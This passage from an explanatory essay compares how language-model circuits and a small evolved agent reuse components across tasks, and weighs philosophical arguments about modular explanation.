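where $\Delta_A^B$ is the drop in accuracy on task $A$ after silencing the circuit for task $B$. Suppose accuracy on addition falls by 60 points without the addition circuit, and by 50, 55, 60, 65 and 65 points without each of the other five. The average of those five is 59, so the gap is 1. The addition circuit matters for addition, but hardly more than the others do.

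They calculated attributions by two methods, EAP-IG and RelP, which differ mainly in how they compute the gradient.

| Nodes | Method | Median consistency | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Single neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Single neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

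Circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks were stable across examples, but silencing another task's circuit hurt performance on a task about as much as silencing the task's own. Circuits of single neurons were specific to their tasks, but most of the neurons changed from one example to the next. This contrast remained when Li and Subramani held components at their average activity instead of setting them to zero.

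### Measuring overlap with the Jaccard index

The low specificity of the larger units follows from how much their circuits overlap. The Jaccard index of two sets is the number of members they share divided by the number in either:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

The index is 0 if the sets share nothing and 1 if they are identical. With heads and MLP blocks as nodes, two tasks' circuits had an average index of 0.56 under EAP-IG. If each circuit has 100 parts and they share $x$, together they have $200-x$ distinct parts, so $x/(200-x)=0.56$ and $x\approx 72$. Two random selections of 10% of the nodes would share about ten of their 100 parts, an index of about 0.05.

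Merullo and colleagues' 25 heads out of 32 give an index of 0.78. Li and Subramani found substantial overlap even between addition and science questions, so overlap alone is weak evidence of a shared algorithm. The two studies' figures aren't directly comparable, because Merullo and colleagues counted only attention heads, while much of the overlap Li and Subramani found comes from MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. The other three were attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the marker at the beginning of the text, whatever the task.

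In the two Gemma models, the overlap was almost unavoidable. Each has only 26 MLP blocks, and a typical example's circuit had 24 nodes, nearly all of them MLP blocks. Any two sets of 24 blocks chosen from 26 share at least 22, which gives an index of at least 0.85. Silencing that many blocks would also ruin performance on most tasks. But this problem doesn't explain the whole result, because the specificity gaps under EAP-IG were also close to zero in the other three models, where circuits contained many more heads.

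The 5.4-point specificity gap under Li and Subramani's other method, RelP, comes almost entirely from the Gemma models, which had gaps of about 13 points. In the other three models, the gap was about one point or less in either direction. RelP's circuits of heads and blocks also had less effect on their own tasks, which limits how large their specificity gaps could be. Compared with silencing random components of the same types, silencing one of these circuits lowered accuracy by an extra 11% of its original value on average, against 56% for EAP-IG.

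The methods often selected different components for the same task. Their circuits for the same task had an average index of only 0.23, lower than the 0.56 between circuits that EAP-IG found for different tasks. A claim that two tasks share a circuit therefore depends on the search method as well as the model.

### Why the neurons vary between examples

In Gemma 2 2B, the circuit for a single example contained about 24,000 neurons, but only about 2,200 on average recurred often enough to enter the task's circuit. Across the five models, silencing these recurring neurons usually reduced accuracy considerably, but it did not change accuracy on the name task.

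Li and Subramani investigated the exception in Gemma 2 2B using sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to break a model's activity into features that may each represent one concept. Accuracy stayed at 100% when they silenced the 256 features that recurred across examples of the name task, but the correct name became far less probable when they silenced the top features for each individual example. They concluded that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary with the example.

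Something similar may happen in other tasks. A model may use the same general procedure for every sum while different neurons handle different numbers. Low consistency therefore does not prove that a model uses an unrelated method for each example. Using features as nodes did not remove the trade-off. In the same model, feature circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits and, on average, only somewhat more consistent.

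### Neurons shared within a cognitive domain

Closely related tasks may still share neurons. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, using six models with between 24 and 123 billion parameters. They gave the models 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. They chose these domains to match networks that neuroscientists have described in the human brain.

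For each task, Han and colleagues selected the 0.1% of neurons with the highest attributions, between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model. They then gave the model a problem from a different task and replaced those neurons' activity with their activity on an altered version of that problem that had a different answer.

| | Tasks in the same domain | Tasks in different domains |
|---|---|---|
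| Average Jaccard index | 0.129 | 0.030 |
| Average drop in accuracy | 25.9% | 2.5% |

For sets of 1,000 neurons, these indices correspond to about 229 shared neurons between tasks in the same domain and 58 between tasks in different domains. Two random selections of 0.1% of neurons would share about one. Tasks in different domains therefore share far more top neurons than expected by chance, though even two tasks in the same domain differ in over three-quarters of them.

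The contrast was clearest for language, where the drops were 20.4% within the domain and 0.5% on other tasks. It was weakest for social reasoning, where the drops were 7.9% and 2.0% and the difference was not statistically significant.

The size of the drops depends on the type of lesion. Replacing activity with activity from a problem with a different answer pushes the model towards a mistake. When Han and colleagues instead held the neurons at their average activity in Qwen2.5-32B, the drop was 8.0% rather than 32.9% within formal reasoning, and 1.8% rather than 14.9% within physical reasoning. The contrast between domains remained, but the model could do most of the problems without the information in those neurons. Other neurons may carry the same information, which is a known limit of single lesions.

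Tasks within a domain also resemble each other on the surface. Seven of the nine physical tasks, for example, use the same prompt format. Two checks by Han and colleagues suggest that this resemblance does not fully explain the shared neurons. Tasks in the same domain still shared more neurons after the researchers accounted for similarity in the prompts' wording or meaning. GPT-2, which fails most of the reasoning tasks, showed a division between language and everything else but not between the three kinds of reasoning. However, the researchers measured attribution only at the last token before the answer, so some of the shared neurons may help to produce a type of answer, such as a number, without doing the reasoning that leads to it.

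The strength of the division also depends on how many neurons the researchers include. The overlap within domains was 5.4 times the overlap across domains for the top 0.05% of neurons, but only 1.4 times for the top 5%. Larger selections from the same pool overlap more, which explains part of this decline. The decline also suggests that the specialised neurons are concentrated at the top of the ranking.

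### Circuits for variants of one task

Even for a single task, a language model may use more than one circuit. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) made 32 variants of four tasks by changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter. The name task, for instance, could involve two people or three. They found a circuit for each variant and tested whether each circuit was nearly as faithful on another variant as that variant's own circuit.

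The comparison covered 136 pairs of variants across three models. Both circuits transferred in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in seven. But 101 of the pairs come from one task, in which the model recalls which object is in a given box, so the totals mostly reflect that task. Circuits for completing a repeated sequence transferred in both directions every time.

In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit found mainly on sums of three numbers also worked for sums of two, but the reverse was not true. Transfer in only one direction may mean that one mechanism includes the other.

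Averaging over examples can hide such differences. Rai and colleagues searched for one circuit using an equal mix of arithmetic and box questions. The combined circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on boxes, although the circuit for arithmetic alone scored −0.17 on boxes. Of the combined circuit's connections, 15% were shared with only the separate arithmetic circuit, 55% with only the box circuit, 28% with both and 2% with neither. The search had combined two largely different mechanisms, which the faithfulness scores did not reveal.

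Overlap was a poor guide to transfer. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for those that transferred one way and 0.45 for those that didn't transfer. Among the ten tasks studied in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025), by contrast, circuits for grammar and word forms overlapped little with one another, yet they performed each other's tasks better than they performed reasoning or factual tasks. Overlap may predict transfer poorly because the Jaccard index counts every part of a circuit equally, even when a task depends mainly on a few parts.

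The index also does not show whether a shared part does the same job in different tasks. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads whose output corresponds to words describing the task. On average, 73% of these heads were the same whether a prompt gave instructions or examples. But one head's output corresponded to "cities" when the model had to name a capital, and to "companies" when it had to name a product's manufacturer.

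### How the results fit together

The size of the units being compared explains much of the apparent conflict. An MLP block in Gemma 2 2B contains 9,216 neurons, so two tasks could use the same blocks but entirely different neurons within them. The Jaccard index would then be 1 for the blocks and 0 for the neurons. Anderson's brain imaging analysis had the same problem, since larger regions appeared to serve more domains.

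Connections can also differ when the components are the same. Suppose one variant of a task uses the connections from component 1 to 3 and from 2 to 4, while another uses those from 1 to 4 and from 2 to 3. Both use all four components but share no connections. Li and Subramani compared components, whereas Rai and colleagues compared connections and deliberately varied the prompts. High consistency in the first study therefore doesn't contradict the failed transfers in the second.

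The choice of tasks matters too. Li and Subramani's six tasks included only one closely related pair, the easy and hard science questions. No other pair's neuron circuits overlapped substantially. Han and colleagues tested many related tasks, including nine kinds of arithmetic. Neurons that specialised in families of tasks would produce both results. Neither experiment shows how far neurons specialise in individual tasks within a family, because Li and Subramani had so few related tasks and Han and colleagues did not silence a task's own neurons.

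Finally, Han and colleagues added up attributions over all examples before ranking the neurons. A neuron with very high attributions in 30% of examples could reach their top 0.1%, but it would be left out of a circuit that included only neurons with high attributions in at least half of the examples. A model can therefore have a recognisable set of neurons for arithmetic while using different neurons from that set for different sums.

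### From small agents to language models

Benson and colleagues found that small networks performing the same three control tasks could differ in how much they reused neurons, and language models differ in this way too. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) compares the top 0.5% of neurons for each of seven tasks. In two Gemma models, at least 5% of the selected neurons were shared between tasks, whereas in GPT-OSS-20B one task shared almost none with the others.

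The counting argument for the agent that sorts objects and balances a pole does not apply to language models, because it depended on the agent having only two interneurons. The main models that Li and Subramani, and Han and colleagues, studied have between about 230,000 and 2.5 million MLP neurons. Nobody knows the minimum number of neurons each task needs, so researchers have to measure sharing instead of deducing it from the size of the network.

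The analysis of attractors doesn't carry over easily to transformers either. A transformer predicts the next token by passing information through a fixed number of layers, so it has no settling process from which to draw a phase portrait.

The largest difference from the agents is that the language models in the circuit experiments have no body and no closed loop. The prompt is fixed and the test ends with the answer, so nothing the model does changes the problem. These experiments therefore can't reveal the kind of reuse found in the agent that sorts and balances, where interneuron activity was nearly the same in two tasks and the object outside the agent distinguished them. Language models do have feedback in ordinary use, since each token they produce becomes part of their next input, and a model that operates software also receives the results of its actions. To look for the same kind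 of reuse in a model that operates software, researchers would have to trace its circuits repeatedly while it works and record the software's state along with the model's activity.

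## Whether a reused part can be explained on its own

Evolved agents, trained recurrent networks and language models all reuse some components across tasks. Some researchers treat this reuse as evidence against modules, and it may also undermine modular explanation. The agent that sorts objects and balances a pole is a good test case because it uses both of its interneurons for both tasks, and its designers know all its equations and parameters.

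### The argument against modules

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A module has one job.
2. A reused part has several jobs.
3. What a reused part is doing at a given moment depends on its context, which includes the task under way and the other parts that are active.
4. A modular explanation has to explain each part without its context.
5. Therefore, a system built from reused parts has no modular explanation.

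The idea that a module has one job owes much to the philosopher Jerry Fodor's 1983 book *The Modularity of Mind*. Colombo (2013), in *Moving forward and beyond the modularity debate*, lists Fodor's nine marks of a module. The closest to "one job" is domain specificity, which means a module handles only one kind of content, such as faces or sentences. Fodor's modules also work quickly and automatically, use little information from the rest of the mind, and produce simple outputs. The rest of the mind has limited access to what happens inside them. Each has a fixed neural architecture, breaks down in characteristic ways, and develops on a characteristic timetable.

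According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009), evolutionary psychologists use a less strict notion of a module than Fodor did and consider more of the mind modular. Anderson argues mainly against anatomical modularity, the claim that each functional module has its own small, well-defined piece of neural tissue. Few people defend a strong version of this claim, but Anderson notes that the neuropsychologist Max Coltheart lists anatomical modularity among the basic assumptions behind research on patients with brain injuries.

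Anderson holds that reused parts have several functions, and accepts that this makes context important. We cannot tell from activity in Broca's area alone whether someone is using language or preparing a movement, so we have to look at what else is active. Anderson still considers dividing a system into parts an effective strategy, but thinks it needs to be supplemented by a search for patterns across the whole network.

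The argument's weak point is the word "job", which can mean either a task that a part contributes to or the operation it performs. A reused part contributes to several tasks, but it may perform the same operation in each, and we only need to describe that operation to explain the part on its own. The argument works only if the operation changes too. Toskos Dils and Flusberg (2010), in *Massive redeployment or distributed modularity?*, argue that Anderson's theory is open to some of the same criticisms as modular theories. In his reply, Anderson interprets them as doubting that local circuits have fixed operations.

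### One working and many uses

The distinction between a circuit's working and its uses is meant to remove this ambiguity. Bergeron's *Functional independence and cognitive architecture* applies it to Broca's area. The area's working may be to put items in sequence, and its uses include speaking, following music and handling objects. Anderson suggests two other possible workings. One is an ordered set of storage slots, which could help represent both fingers and numbers. The other is an operation that re-centres a grid on any of its points, which could help aim the eyes, shift attention or read Braille. Anderson calls the claim that researchers will find such workings an "empirical bet" and admits that the evidence may count against it.

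Bergeron also defines what it means for a part to have a working of its own. A system S is functionally independent of another system O, with respect to a working W, if S performs W and could do so even if O did nothing. "Could" means that S has the machinery for W and would perform it if something else supplied the information that normally comes from O. For example, Broca's area needs information about speech sounds from another region, the superior temporal sulcus. Damage to that region would stop Broca's area from contributing to speech, but Broca's area could still put movements in sequence. It would also sequence speech sounds if the information about them arrived by another route.

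We can study the agent's interneurons separately from its sensory neurons, even though the agent cannot function without its sensors. If we disconnected the sensory neurons and fed the interneurons a recording of the same signals, the interneurons would respond exactly as before.

The systems for catching and balancing fail the test. Bergeron points out that two systems with a shared part cannot be functionally independent, because neither could work if every part of the other did nothing. The agent uses both interneurons for catching and both for balancing. It has parts that we can explain separately, but there isn't one for each task.

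Functional independence is also very easy to achieve in a simulation. Every simulated neuron applies the same equation to whatever input it receives, so each is functionally independent of the others. We can use the definition to justify explaining a part alone, but not to determine which division into parts will be useful.

### Is "keep one object on one ray" a working?

Candadai and Izquierdo describe the agent's interneurons as tracking an object along a single ray during the phase when their activity is the same in both tasks. This tracking doesn't meet Anderson's definition of a working, which has to be the same in everything the circuit contributes to. The interneurons also help the agent avoid lines by moving away from them, and at the start of some circle trials they help move the circle from the centre of the agent's view to the corner.

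The description is also only approximate for the pole. In Candadai and Izquierdo's recordings, the circle touches only ray 1, whereas the pole swings around ray 3 and also crosses rays 4, 5 and 6. The rays are 5 degrees apart, and each detects the pole only within 1 degree of its direction, so the pole is invisible over three-fifths of the space between neighbouring rays. The two tasks have an intermittent signal in common.

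Besides, keeping an object on a ray is something the whole agent does. The interneurons only turn incoming signals into outgoing ones, and whether the object stays on the ray also depends on the motors, the body and the object. So tracking is closer to a use of the interneurons than to what they do themselves.

A better candidate for the interneurons' working comes from the analysis of attractors. The interneurons have one resting point for any given input, so their working could be to move towards it. This description is simple and holds for catching, avoiding and balancing. However, we can predict little about the agent's behaviour from it unless we also know where the resting point lies for each input and how the motors respond.

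Some of this stability is guaranteed because the network's parameters never change. A more demanding test would replace the interneurons with a simple rule, as Aharonov-Barki and colleagues did with a command neuron. If a rule fitted to the catching task also balanced the pole, one simple description would be enough for both tasks.

In a commentary published with Anderson's article, the philosophers Brendan Ritchie and Peter Carruthers accept that a part with one function can have many uses. But they find it implausible that the same computation could represent different things on different occasions, because the systems that receive its output would have no way to determine how to use it. The agent avoids this problem because its motor neurons receive the same signals whether the object is a circle or a pole, and the same push works for both. The objection applies only when different uses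 require different responses.

### Modules as groups in a network

Another reply is to look for modules among groups of parts. Stanley and De Brigard (2016), in *Modularity in network neuroscience and neural reuse*, argue that algorithms for finding groups in a network can identify specialised subsystems whose members work together, and that this is consistent with neural reuse. In brain imaging, researchers often link two regions if their activity rises and falls together. A region might then belong to one group during reading and another during reaching. Anderson similarly suggests that networks of regions may be devoted to particular uses even though single regions aren't.

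The agent's wiring contains no such groups, because both interneurons connect to all the same neurons. We can check this with the modularity score $Q$, ignoring the direction of the 22 connections and treating them as equally strong. The most even division puts one interneuron with four of the other neurons and the second interneuron with the remaining five. Half of the connections are then inside the groups, and

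$$Q=\frac{11}{22}-\left[\left(\frac{21}{44}\right)^2+\left(\frac{23}{44}\right)^2\right]\approx-0.001$$

No other division scores above zero, which is the score for leaving all 11 neurons in one group.

Grouping neurons by activity works a little better. In the phase when the interneurons behave identically, the catching group consists of ray 1's sensory neuron, the interneurons and the motor neurons. The balancing group has the same interneurons and motor neurons, but its sensory neurons are those for rays 3 to 6. This preserves the premise that a module has one job, since each group has only one. But most of what we want to explain happens in the neurons the groups share, so we still need to know how those neurons work.

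### Changing one task without the other

Some definitions of a module do not depend on how many jobs it does. Bergeron quotes one from Sternberg, under which two processes are modules if and only if each can be changed independently of the other. The philosopher John Zerilli, who has revised the idea of a module to account for neural reuse, also treats separate modifiability as what matters.

Carruthers uses a similar definition and expects modules to share parts wherever sharing is efficient. Anderson considers this inconsistent, arguing that if two functions need separately modifiable systems, those systems can't share parts, since improving a shared part for one function may alter the other. Ritchie and Carruthers reply that two modules only have to differ somewhere, because evolution or injury can then change one of them where they differ. They add that the modules could even share all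 their parts, as long as the connections between those parts differed.

The two sides have different changes in mind. A change to a shared part may affect both functions, while a change to an unshared part or connection may affect only one. So when we ask whether two functions are separately modifiable, we also have to say which changes would separate them.

Eight of the agent's 22 connections run between the interneurons or from the interneurons to the motor neurons. The agent uses them in both tasks, so changing them is likely to affect both. The other 14 come from the sensory neurons, two from each ray, and are the best places to look for a change that affects only one task.

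Disabling ray 1 should disrupt catching, because the agent tracks circles with it, but should do little harm to balancing. Ray 1 points 15 degrees away from vertical and the pole starts within 9 degrees of vertical, so a pole that the agent balances well should rarely reach the ray. It would be better to disable ray 1 by holding its sensory neuron at the output it has when nothing is in view than by cutting the neuron's two connections. That output can be above zero, and both tasks may rely on it.

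Balancing would be harder to damage without also damaging catching. The agent needs rays 3 to 6 to detect the pole, but a circle that starts overhead also crosses the central rays before the agent moves it to the corner. Disabling these rays would probably stop the agent from catching some circles too. Candadai and Izquierdo did not perform these lesions, so both predictions are untested. If they are right, we could damage catching alone but not balancing alone, and only by interfering with the agent's inputs. This falls far short of a modular system, in which one part can be replaced while the others are kept.

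Defenders of modules also argue that shared parts would cause too much interference. Anderson replies that most environments don't pose all their problems at once, so a shared circuit can usually serve one purpose at a time. The agent in the experiment had the same advantage, because catching and balancing took place in separate trials and Candadai and Izquierdo reset the agent between them. If a circle fell while the agent was balancing a pole, signals from both objects would add together in the same two interneurons, and the agent would probably do badly at one task or both. An agent with separate interneurons for each task could at least process the two signals separately, although it would still have only one body to move.

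### Modularity as a matter of degree

In 1962 Herbert Simon introduced the idea of a nearly decomposable system, in which interactions within each part are much stronger than interactions between parts. We can explain each part alone with only a small error, but the error grows as the interactions between parts get stronger.

In the invented two-neuron network from the analysis of attractors, with weights of 2 and −2, neuron 1's resting state moved from 0 to about 0.81 when its input rose by 1. If we had explained neuron 1 alone and treated neuron 2's output as constant, we would have predicted a resting state of 1. That prediction is wrong because neuron 1 excites neuron 2, which then inhibits neuron 1 more strongly.

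| Weights between the neurons | Prediction from neuron 1 alone | Actual state | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and −2 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 0.2 and −0.2 | 1.00 | 0.998 | 0.002 |

Making the connections ten times weaker reduces the error about 80-fold, because the disturbance has to pass through both connections to get back to neuron 1.

The two-task agent could evolve larger weights than either of these, so its interneurons may interact strongly. We would need the evolved values to know how well we could explain each interneuron alone. The answer wouldn't depend on how many tasks the interneurons serve, since two neurons that serve both tasks could interact weakly enough that each is easy to explain alone, while two that serve different tasks could interact so strongly that we can't understand either without the other. Reuse is therefore a poor guide to whether a system is nearly decomposable.

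Simon also used a story about two watchmakers to argue that complex systems tend to be built from modules. One assembles each watch piece by piece and has to start again after any interruption. The other makes small, stable sub-assemblies and combines them. If a watch has 1,000 pieces and each piece carries a 1% chance of interruption, the first watchmaker's chance of finishing a watch in one attempt is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 1 in 23,000. The second watchmaker's chance of finishing a ten-piece sub-assembly in one attempt is $0.99^{10}$, or about 90%. Carruthers takes this as a reason to expect that evolution adds each new function as a distinct subsystem.

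Anderson answers that the story is more convincing about how a complex system first appears than about how it develops later. Once many parts exist, evolution can combine them in new ways to do something new. The two-task agent fits this answer fairly well. Candadai and Izquierdo evolved their best agent by selecting only for balancing for 500 generations, then for both tasks for another 1,500. Evolution added sorting without adding any neurons or a separate subsystem.

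However, the weights could keep changing during those 1,500 generations. Anderson uses "neural reuse" only when a part gains a new use without changing how it works, and calls a change in how it works "plasticity". By that standard, we can't tell whether the agent acquired sorting by reuse, although the finished network clearly uses the same neurons for both tasks. The network is also so small, with 32 parameters, that the watchmakers' problem hardly applies.

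### Explaining from the top down and from the bottom up

The replies so far depend on the assumption that parts with stable workings will help to explain a system's tasks. Gessell and De Brigard (2018) question this in *The Discontinuity of Levels in Cognitive Science*. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's method of dividing a mind into simpler and simpler subsystems. Memory, for example, might consist of an encoder and a retriever, each made of still simpler parts. Dennett originally expected the process to end with neurons, which would be simple enough for a machine to replace. By 2017 he had come to see neurons as much more complex and better described as small agents.

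Gessell and De Brigard argue that bottom-up and top-down explanations may then fail to connect. Suppose we study a network of neurons from the bottom up and find that it predicts whether some property P is present. We may also have a detailed top-down account of memory in which P never appears. Both could be correct, yet we would be unable to match the network to any step in remembering. Gessell and De Brigard present this as a possibility and do not offer a real case.

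The two-task agent comes close to being an example of this. Working from the top down, we might divide sorting into finding the object, identifying its shape, deciding whether to approach and moving. We might divide balancing into measuring the pole's lean and how fast the lean is changing, then working out how hard to push. Working from the bottom up, we find that the interneurons respond to the total signal from the sensory neurons. A circle on ray 1 and a pole swinging around ray 3 produce the same total at matching moments. This total, the agent's version of property P, is essential to explaining the interneurons but isn't a step in either task.

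The agent's neurons are very simple, each modeled by one equation, so the mismatch can arise without the complex neurons that led Gessell and De Brigard to expect it.

After studying the network, we can replace the original list of steps for catching and balancing with a better one, in which the agent brings the object to a suitable position and then tracks it. These steps match a change in the interneurons' activity, which differs between the tasks during the first step and coincides during the second. The same neurons carry out both steps, but at different times, so researchers can still study each step separately, for instance by disabling a connection only while the agent is tracking. This keeps much of what is useful about modular explanation without assigning each step to its own neurons.

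### When the same activity produces different behaviour

According to an objection from embodiment, even a complete account of every neuron would not explain some cases of reuse. In the two-task agent, the same interneuron activity accompanies catching in one trial and balancing in another, so the activity can't account for the difference in behaviour. No way of dividing up the network could explain it either, because what distinguishes the two cases is outside the network. Candadai and Izquierdo conclude that only a study of the brain, body and environment together could explain this form of reuse.

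In 2010, Anderson considered a similar possibility, that one network might often serve truly different uses with no detectable neural difference. Anderson wrote that this would leave a large gap in the explanation of behaviour that nobody yet knew how to fill, and challenged those who stress context to find such cases and describe an approach that would make sense of them.

The agent only partly meets this description, because someone who recorded its sensory neurons could still tell the tasks apart. But this doesn't answer the objection, because nothing in the network explains why the same push has different results in the two tasks. To explain that, we need to know how poles and circles move.

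A defender of modular explanation can reply that we should define a module together with its inputs and effects. A pump moves water the same way whether it is cooling an engine or emptying a cellar. To explain the cooling, we describe the pump, what flows into it and what the water does next, but we can still explain the pump on its own.

We can apply the reply to the agent by writing its interneurons and motor neurons as one part of a larger system. Let $s$ be their states, $y$ the signals from the sensory neurons and $a$ the acceleration of the body. Then

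$$\frac{ds}{dt}=f(s,y), \qquad a=g(s)$$

The functions $f$ and $g$ are the same in both tasks. What differs is how the object produces $y$ and how it responds to $a$:

| | Circle | Pole |
|---|---|---|
| Signal on a ray | Stronger when the circle is closer | Strongest when the pole lines up with the ray, and zero if it is more than 1 degree away |
| Effect of the agent's acceleration on the object | None, since the circle falls at a constant 0.3 units per second | Changes how fast the pole tips |

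We can study each part alone and then combine the equations. This is still a modular explanation, but some of its modules are outside the network. It also meets Anderson's challenge, because the equations explain how the same activity can have different results.

The reply works less well if we count the effects as part of the module. We would then have a catching module, made up of the neurons and the circle, and a balancing module, made up of the same neurons and the pole. Each would have one job, but we could not find either by looking inside the agent, and every new object the agent learned to handle would add another module without any change to its neurons. It is more useful to define the module by the signals it receives and sends, and to describe their effects on the world separately.

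Even when we can explain each part separately, much of the explanation of the agent's behaviour comes from combining those accounts, because the agent's movements and what it senses affect each other. To predict that the agent would hold a falling circle at the corner of its view, we have to solve the equations for the neurons and the circle's motion together, or run the simulation. The stronger this feedback is, the less we can learn about the agent's behaviour from any one part, even if we understand that part perfectly.
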